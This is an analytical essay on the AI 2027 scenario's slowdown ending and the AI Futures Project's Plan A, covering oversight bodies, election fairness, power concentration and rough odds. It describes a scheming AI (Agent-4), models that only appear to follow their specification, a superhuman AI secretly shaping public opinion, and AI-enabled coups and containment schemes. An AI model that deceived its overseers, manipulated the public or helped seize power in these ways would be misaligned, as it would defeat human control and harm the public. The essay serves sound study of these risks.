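In March 2028, the committee has to decide how politicians may use Safer-3, which could be the best campaign adviser in the world. Some members want it to advise the government on which policies people want. Others reply that, by the same argument, opposing candidates should get that advice too. The committee grants both major parties equal access, partly out of principle and partly because a member might otherwise alert Congress, the courts or the public.

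The Vice President is trailing badly at this point. He campaigns on the administration's record of preventing OpenBrain from creating dangerous superintelligence, and OpenBrain creates Safer-4 the following month. By September he has a five-point lead, after the government releases more information, the arms build-up slows and the two countries make peace. He wins easily in November.

Both candidates can get the same advice from the AI, but the incumbent side still has an advantage in the election. Only the administration can sign a treaty or release government secrets, and the committee includes the President and several of his allies but few supporters of the opposition. Incumbents always have some of these advantages, but superhuman advice could make them more valuable.

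The public version of Safer-4 could also influence voters. OpenBrain instructs it to improve people's feelings about AI, and Kokotajlo and Lifland note that the public doesn't know this. A better opinion of AI would probably help the administration that promoted it. *AI 2027* doesn't count this as helping one candidate, but a hidden campaign by a superhuman AI makes it harder to call the election fair.

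When voters ask who controls the AIs, the Vice President mentions a group of national security experts and technocrats but gives no details. His opponent says Congress should be in charge instead of an unelected committee, and the Vice President replies that Congress would be too slow. The public is mostly satisfied.

In his essay for MIRI, Max Harms says the lack of partisanship before the election "smells like hopium", or wishful thinking. If AI is going well and the government is this involved, he expects Trump to seek a third term. That could cause deep political divisions and end the cooperation in the story. If it didn't, Harms expects Trump to have the AIs do whatever is necessary to get him re-elected.

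His objection applies to any President on the committee, not only Trump, because any President would have a strong reason to use the AIs to keep his party in power. The other members could see in the logs what the President was doing, but they would still have to be willing and able to stop him. The objection would hold even if the prediction about a third term were wrong. That prediction is very specific, and the Constitution doesn't allow anyone to be elected President more than twice.

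### Whether the committee gives up its power

The election leaves the committee in control of the AIs. *AI 2027* doesn't expect the committee to keep this control for long without interfering in politics, because people are likely to realise how much power it has and demand that democratic institutions take over. The committee would then have to give up its power or use the AIs to undermine democracy. *AI 2027* considers both outcomes plausible.

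A committee member who wanted to share power could tell Congress or the press about a plot. Congress couldn't do much if every AI opposed it, but neither side of a divided committee could use the AIs for itself alone. Other members might then rather share control with Congress than defend a power grab in public. A larger group would be more likely to include people who care about outsiders, and those people could delay a further power grab until voters had a say.

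Other members would have reasons to keep control. Some are ambitious and have no moral objection. Others might fear that if they lost power, superintelligent investigators would expose their past crimes. Safer-∞, the constantly improving successor to Safer-4, might also offer them a low-risk, nonviolent plan that looks democratic. They could remove or overrule members who objected, or win them over with concessions.

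The committee's rules make the first path harder, because a member who asked an AI how to approach Congress would leave a record that every other member could read. Someone could still talk to a journalist without using AI, but by 2029 the government has a superintelligent surveillance system. The system is mostly used only against real crime, but the people who control the AIs could change that.

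Kokotajlo and Lifland say that cheap AI should help people find out who really runs their country. They would count it as subverting democracy if the committee permanently kept honest superintelligent AI from the public. In their story, the AI adviser on people's phones already tries to answer honestly "except on certain topics", and Safer-∞ uses public relations to reduce dissent. They don't specify the topics, but if one of them is the committee's power, the committee has already begun to keep honest AI from the public.

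The public might never see the decision being made. AI 2027 predicts that Safer-4 would have foreseen the conflict, so the main struggle would probably have taken place in 2028. By 2030, committee members would know whether their hold on power was secure, even if nobody else did.

### Who the ending is good for

By 2030, most people are much better off than they would have expected in 2025. Robots are common, new cures arrive quickly, and basic income and foreign aid have ended poverty even in developing countries. Inequality still rises sharply. The richest investors become trillionaires, but even they have less power than the few people who control the AIs.

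China's Communist Party loses power around 2030, when its AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress pro-democracy protests and the protests become a bloodless coup with help from drones. Elections follow. The American and Chinese superintelligences have planned this for years, after making the treaty that allows it. Similar events take place elsewhere, and countries join a federal world government that is called the United Nations but is clearly under American control.

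Chinese citizens gain elections, but they may not gain much power over the AIs that made those elections possible. Nobody outside the United States has a clear way to influence the committee. In March 2028, its members ask whether the Spec should serve all humans or just Americans, then mostly avoid the question because they have more urgent work. Safer-4 seems to have its own answer, because when it bargains with DeepCent-2, it expects to help its overseers fill the universe with colonies of "Americans and their allies". The overseers aren't yet ambitious enough to want this.

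If Safer-∞ can bring down a government without violence, as it does in the coup, the committee could use it to do the same in the United States. Americans would have to rely on the committee's restraint or the AI's refusal to prevent that. Kokotajlo and Lifland compare the committee to C. S. Lewis's "Conditioners", a small group that can shape everyone who comes after it. They use the same comparison for Agent-4 and its Chinese counterpart in the race ending.

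Rodriguez and Cox describe the scenario's two endings as human extinction and "an irreversible concentration of power". The authors are less certain about the second, because the committee might still give up control. *AI 202X*, a follow-up scenario on the forum LessWrong, also mentions the risk of a power grab in the slowdown ending. Harms lists "fears of oligarchy", or rule by a small group, among the pressures that could destabilize its politics. Oligarchy is a fair description of the committee's rule while it controls the AIs, even if most people live well under it.

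### Oversight at the end of 2026

No American oversight body in 2026 had powers like the committee's. The closest in appearance was September's White House Accord. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company agreed to set up four layers of oversight:

- controls that monitor its models during training and use
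- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an outside auditor
- an independent committee of its board that reviews the audits and enforces fixes

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The government therefore can't use it to compel a company to do anything. A board committee could force its own company to fix a problem, if its directors understood the problem. OpenBrain's board is a discouraging example, because *AI 2027* compares the staff's limited ability to follow their own AIs to the board's relationship with the company.

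CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that officials and the companies agreed on the first deadlines on 3 December. The companies are to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December. They committed to setting minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and aim to have their board committees meet by then. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was considering whether to give the Accord legal force.

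Trump also created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported on 4 October that Clayton would lead it. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth among the members. The force has 120 days to report to Trump on AI risks, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and other subjects.

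The Force can recommend rules but has no reported power to impose them on companies. Under its charter, it is reportedly supposed to consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. It also reports to the President and his chief of staff, so it would be a weak check on a President who wanted the AIs to serve him.

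The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has more power. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, who is also a vice chair of the Force, has opened an investigation into several AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices. Baker Botts expects the FTC to compel executives to testify and hand over documents. The testimony and documents could reveal that a company had misled its customers, but they wouldn't give the FTC a vote on the goals of the company's next model.

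Outside evaluators have examined an AI company from the inside, though without comparable legal powers. METR and Redwood Research published a warning after reviewing OpenAI in October, but an evaluator who depends on a company for access can't order it to stop using a model.

Illinois has gone further by requiring annual independent audits of how developers of the most advanced models handle safety, as Edinger (2026) explains in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, Senate Bill 315, in July 2026. Dougherty (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* that its drafters modelled it on laws in California and New York. CBS News' *With new Democratic Congress incoming* says the law is aimed at models that bring in more than $500 million a year.

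An annual audit would be too slow for the slowdown ending, because the whole sequence could fit between two audits. OpenBrain goes from Safer-1 to Safer-4 in six months, and the treaty with China follows three months later. The Illinois law also defines catastrophic risk in terms of deaths, serious injuries and property damage, so the definition might not cover a bloodless power grab.

Federal officials have also challenged state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that a December 2025 executive order told the attorney general to create a task force to fight those laws in court. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, the bill that would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a dangerous model, would also have stopped states from imposing new audit requirements on AI developers.

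Representative Lori Trahan's planned rewrite of the bill would instead let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal law does. She released a summary on 19 November but not the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The bill covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations.

States and the industry still disagreed about the federal proposal in December. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Utah state representative Doug Fiefia objects to a provision that would override state laws for three years, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." In *AI 2027*, the Oversight Committee takes only about that long to go from its first vote to control of the AIs behind a world government.

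## How much luck the ending needs

Kokotajlo and his co-authors do not want anyone to use the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* as a plan. In a closing note, they call the scenario "a forecast, not a recommendation". They don't endorse many of the actions in either ending, and they think the slowdown ending "makes optimistic technical alignment assumptions". It is their best guess at how humanity could muddle through with "luck, rude awakenings, pivots, intense technical alignment effort, and virtuous people winning power struggles".

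In the story, Agent-4's wrong guess in the noise test is part of the luck, the leaked memo is a rude awakening, and the return to readable reasoning is a pivot. A company could prepare for the pivot and the research, but it can't arrange for its AI to make a mistake, and it has little control over who wins a power struggle in the White House.

The closing note also claims that many people seem to be aiming for something like this ending, "most notably Anthropic and OpenAI". But in a footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland say that most of these people are arguably aiming for something closer to the race ending, which they expect to go well because they think the AIs won't be misaligned. Kokotajlo and Lifland also report, based on personal conversations, that most people at the leading AI companies don't think they will need to slow down.

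That was in April 2025. Both companies have since briefly paused some of their training and endorsed the July 2026 letter on pacing AI, so their leaders now accept that they may have to slow down. But neither company gave up its best model for a weaker one, the way OpenBrain does in the slowdown ending.

### What odds the authors give

*AI 2027* gives no probability for either ending. In his essay for MIRI, Max Harms reads it as predicting "a strong chance" that all humans will be effectively dead within six years, which is also his own best guess. He recalls Kokotajlo saying on a podcast that he is much less pessimistic about superintelligence if it arrives after 2030. Neither remark gives a figure for the slowdown ending.

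*AI 2027* doesn't report how its roughly 25 tabletop exercises ended, so readers can't use them to estimate the odds of a good ending. Harms asked Kokotajlo to compile statistics from his notes. These would be most useful for studying human decisions, such as how often someone playing the President or a chief executive chooses to slow down under pressure. They would be much weaker evidence about alignment, because if the organisers decide how hard alignment is in a game, the share of games that end well partly reflects their own assumption.

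### Verdicts on the ending

Harms considers the race ending the only realistic path in the scenario. He calls the slowdown ending "an exercise in hope" and suspects he finds it even less realistic than its authors do. He doesn't object to such exercises, and has written one himself about building AIs that accept correction, but he wants writers to label them clearly. He objects to individual steps in the ending, and he also doesn't see what would keep politics stable through all of them.

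The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reaches a similar verdict in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026). He compares the slowdown ending to a "hail mary pass", a long, desperate throw that an American football team tries when it is about to lose. In his view, AI 2027 made things turn out well to show that this was possible in theory.

Scott Alexander, who helped write the ending, doesn't treat it as much of a success. His *Introducing Plan A* (2026) sums up the outcomes that *AI 2027* portrays as "oligarchy or extinction". The scenario leaves open whether the Oversight Committee gives up its power. Any estimate of the odds depends on whether the goal is for humans to keep control or for most humans to have a say, because an ending in which ten or twenty people rule forever would meet only the first goal.

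Other critics think the danger is exaggerated. The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok, whom Mowshowitz quotes, was responding to the group's later plan, but his argument applies equally to the slowdown ending. He points out that alignment has improved alongside capability so far. Customers want AIs that do as they are told, so he expects companies to keep making progress on alignment without anyone forcing them to. If he is right, OpenBrain would probably have no scheming AI to catch and no need to go back to a weaker model.

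*AI 2027* contains a reply to this argument. A company can observe that its model seems to follow the Spec so far, but it can't check whether the training worked. Kokotajlo and Lifland list three possibilities that the company can't rule out:

- The model follows the Spec for now, as a strategy for achieving some other goal.
- It tries to look as if it follows the Spec.
- It has learned the Spec properly, but only for situations like those in its training.

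In all three cases, customers would see a model that behaves better with each generation. The improvement Tabarrok cites is therefore weak evidence against a scheming AI, though it is good evidence that companies can fix problems they can see. The break-ins of 2026 partly support the reply, since Anthropic's pre-release checks had missed the problem. But Anthropic didn't find that the models had been hiding a long-term plan.

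### Multiplying the odds

Suppose each of the six conditions for the slowdown ending has a 70% chance of holding, independently of the others. The chance that all six hold is 0.7⁶, or about 12%. To raise that to 50%, each condition would need about an 89% chance of holding.

The calculation shows how quickly a series of fairly likely steps becomes unlikely. It is a poor estimate of the odds, however, partly because the conditions are not independent. A country with capable regulators, careful companies and a well-informed President would do better at most of them. Imagine that there is a 50% chance of living in such a country, where each condition has a 90% chance, and a 50% chance of living in a badly run one, where each has a 50% chance. Each condition still has a 70% chance on average, but the chance that all six hold more than doubles:

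| How the conditions are related | Chance of each | Chance that all six hold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 70% | 12% |
| Half the time 90% each, half the time 50% each | 70% on average | 27% |
| All hold or all fail together | 70% | 70% |

Some of the conditions in the story make others more likely. OpenBrain gets strong evidence against Agent-4 only after the committee has voted to slow down, so the vote makes it much more likely that the company catches Agent-4. The investigation then uncovers Agent-4's interpretability research, which helps OpenBrain align later models. A correct estimate would therefore multiply the chance of each step given that the earlier ones succeeded.

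Success at one step can also make another harder. OpenBrain loses its lead over China by slowing down, and AIs that reliably obey orders are more useful to someone who wants to seize power. A person who thinks these effects are strong could reasonably put the probability below 12%.

The calculation also leaves out other routes to a good outcome. If alignment turns out to be easy, only the last two of the six conditions matter: dealing with China and preventing a power grab. At 70% each, both would hold 49% of the time. Someone who sees a 30% chance of easy alignment should then put the overall odds of a good outcome at about 23%, and someone who sees a 90% chance should put them at about 45%. So even someone who agrees with Tabarrok about alignment has reason to worry about China and the committee.

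Superintelligence might also take much longer to arrive. Harms says that nobody associated with *AI 2027* is more than 95% confident that transformative AI will come within twenty years, and he guesses that most of the authors are well below 90%. He expects humanity to be fairly safe if it reaches 2050 without a disaster and without handing the planet over to AI.

On the other hand, the six conditions don't cover everything that could go wrong. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) lists misalignment as one of several ways that AI could lead to catastrophe within a few years. Others include cyberattacks, biological or nuclear weapons, and a shift of world power toward authoritarian countries. If avoiding all of these were a seventh independent condition with a 70% chance of being met, the overall chance would fall from 12% to 8%.

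The number of conditions is also partly a matter of choice. A sceptic could split each of the six in two, assign 70% to all twelve parts out of habit, and get a combined probability of 1.4% for the same story.

### The plan the authors recommend

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published Plan A, a scenario about what it thinks people should do. The announcement, *AI 2040*, calls it "the least bad plan we currently know of". In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo argues in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that none of the default paths through superintelligence are safe.

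Plan A, like *AI 2027*, is written as a story to put its ideas through what Kokotajlo calls "scenario scrutiny". He told Lawfare that many plans for AI prove unworkable once someone works out in detail what it would take to carry them out. Plan A assumes that America makes only good decisions, while other countries act in their own interests and try to thwart America when that would benefit them.

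The scenario also sketches four alternatives, which Mowshowitz summarises:

- Plan B is to sabotage China's AI projects to gain time.
- Plan C is to "burn the lead", using up an advantage over rivals to work on safety.
- Plan D is to race to superintelligence.
- Plan S is to shut down the development of advanced AI.

He describes Plan C as roughly the *AI 2027* scenario with a bit more awareness. The slowdown ending combines Plan C with Plan B, because the United States uses its lead to work on safety while slowing DeepCent with cyberattacks. The authors originally wrote this ending as their hopeful one, but it is now close to their fallback.

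In Plan A, the American President proposes joint regulation to China after several alarming AI releases. The two countries first take control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because few companies design them and few factories make them. They then use sales records and power consumption to find the existing chips, and move nearly all of them to licensed datacenters that each side can inspect. According to Alexander, the monitoring technology would take one or two years to get ready.

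In the early 2030s, companies in both countries train more capable models under a shared capability limit, which the two governments raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop at AIs about as capable as the greatest human experts. These AIs work on alignment, along with medicine and most other problems, inside datacenters designed to contain them even if they are misaligned. Their network connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades, guards search visitors for storage devices, and AIs from other companies and countries monitor everything the models do.

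Around 2040, if people are very sure that the AIs are aligned, they give the AIs what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government. Elected leaders would still make policy, but an AI would control the nuclear weapons and refuse to help with a coup. Superintelligence follows soon afterward in the story, although Alexander would let the AIs take until 2100 if they needed that long.

Plan A handles each of the slowdown ending's six conditions differently:

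| Condition | Slowdown ending | Plan A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catching a scheming AI | OpenBrain has to expose Agent-4 before it builds its successor | Datacenters are designed to contain AIs that nobody has caught scheming |
| Deciding to slow down | Ten people vote 6–4 after a leak | The President acts after public alarm and a 2028 election dominated by AI |
| Readable reasoning | OpenBrain restores it, then gives it up in its best model about four months later | Companies have no race to win, so they keep it and monitor it |
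| Aligning each new model | OpenBrain goes from Safer-1 to Safer-4 in six months | AIs at top human level work on alignment for years before anyone builds more capable ones |
| China | The United States races first, and two AIs make a secret bargain later | The two governments make a deal first and inspect each other's chips |
| Seizing power | A small committee has to restrain itself | Everyone can use the AIs and read the research, and aligned AIs later block coups |

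Plan A's largest improvement is that a single mistake does less damage. Humans lose control within months if OpenBrain fails to catch Agent-4, whereas a scheming AI that inspectors miss in Plan A still has to get past the guards, the other AIs and the slow connections. That AI is also only about as capable as the best humans, so it is much less likely than Safer-4 to find a way around these safeguards.

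Plan A relies on luck mainly at the start, when two rival governments have to agree. Suppose there is a 10% chance that they sign and carry out the deal, and an 80% chance that things go well if they do. The chance of a good outcome through Plan A would then be 8%, compared with 12% in the example for the slowdown ending. But people can try both. If the talks failed and events then followed the slowdown ending, with its 12% chance, the total chance of a good outcome would be about 19%.

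### Why not wait longer

Axios quotes Thomas Larsen as saying that superintelligence should take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. Alexander explains that the group doesn't recommend fifty years because treaties break down, as New START, the American-Russian limit on nuclear weapons, did when Russia suspended it in 2023. Chips and algorithms also improve, so a dangerous AI might eventually fit on hardware that any university could own. By then inspectors could no longer find every place where somebody might train one.

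The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

The figures in *AI 2027* suggest that a secret project could take less time. If research speed depends on computing power as weakly as OpenBrain's small advantage over DeepCent implies, a project with 1.5% of the chips would work at 12% to 47% of full speed. It would then need about two to eight years to do what takes one year at full speed, so a pause until 2040 could be too long. This is a very rough extrapolation, from a fivefold difference in computing power to one of nearly seventyfold. A secret project would probably also have fewer good researchers, which would slow it further.

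### Criticisms of Plan A

Many critics doubt that America and China would agree to a deal. Alexander expects China to want one because it is behind, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. Two commenters whom Mowshowitz discusses disagree with Alexander about what the deal would offer. They think China might accept equality but not permanent second place, while America would insist on staying ahead. Mowshowitz concedes that if they are right, there is probably no deal both sides would sign. But he replies that many agreements looked impossible until shortly before governments made them, and that both countries would have much to gain.

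Another gap, according to a reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement, is that American leaders probably wouldn't leave superintelligence in private hands if they came to believe it was near and dangerous. The Defense Production Act might let them take over the companies, and voters who dislike AI firms could support this. In *AI 2027* the President uses the same law to give OpenBrain its rivals' computing power, so the group has already imagined something similar. A takeover would make Plan A's treaty easier to enforce, but it would give control of the AIs to the few people the plan is meant to restrain.

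Ramez Naam, a technology writer, objects to the restrictions themselves. He accepts that the plan has "anti-authoritarian intent" but thinks its controls on computing and research would violate at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments, which protect free speech and limit government searches. He would change his mind if he saw evidence that AI could improve very rapidly, escape control and act against people. Mowshowitz considers the comparison with authoritarian governments unreasonable, but agrees that the plan's drawbacks are real and not worth accepting if superintelligence is far away.

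Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, doesn't know which side is right about how soon it will come. He likes the plan's provision for mutually assured compute destruction, which lets any of a few powers shut down AI computing worldwide, but not for its opponents alone. He also proposes that both camps decide now which events would count as emergencies, such as unemployment above 25%, and become more open to a slowdown if enough of them happen. That would replace the slowdown ending's newspaper leak with a decision made in advance. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would keep such an agreement, since AI companies have already passed many supposed red lines with hardly a pause.

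Richard Ngo, who helped criticise and improve the plan before publication, finds it hard to tell which parts are goals and which are there for realism. He also thinks AI will transform the economy more slowly than the plan assumes. In the story, an annual payment to every citizen rises from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. Mowshowitz thinks slower growth would leave the recommendations mostly intact. However, slower growth could weaken support for the deal by shrinking the payments, which give voters a reason to accept it.

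Some people who fear superintelligence more than the authors do think Plan A is too weak. Nate Soares of MIRI calls it the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but doubts it would work as written. He expects humans and AIs working together on alignment to settle on wrong answers. Even if nobody could safely build superintelligence with anything like modern methods, he thinks people would probably push ahead. He thinks the plan's main value is the evidence it might produce, which could persuade world leaders to switch to Plan S.

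This criticism applies even more strongly to the slowdown ending. In both stories, humans eventually have to judge alignment research that AIs have done. Plan A gives them years instead of weeks and uses less capable AIs, which should make errors easier to find, but more time helps only if they can recognise a wrong answer. In *AI 2040 Plan A*, a forum discussion, one of the plan's authors concedes that making AIs good enough at philosophy "may be very difficult and not happen by default", and wishes the group had thought about it more carefully.

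A commenter on the AI Futures Project's forum post argues that controlling datacenters won't be enough if researchers can still publish their ideas, because someone might discover an algorithm so efficient that a superhuman AI could run on modest hardware. The commenter would restrict advanced research to people with security clearances and punish them for spreading it, whereas Plan A requires research to be public.

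Another participant asked how the treaty would survive such a discovery. If both governments knew the algorithm, each could secretly run it and neither could tell whether the other had. The commenter admitted that secrecy would only gain time, and put the chance of human extinction within three years of the discovery at 95%, even if only Washington and Beijing had it. One of the plan's authors replied that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to stricter measures if there were enough political support. The author also said that Plan S, the full shutdown, "might even be better than Plan A".
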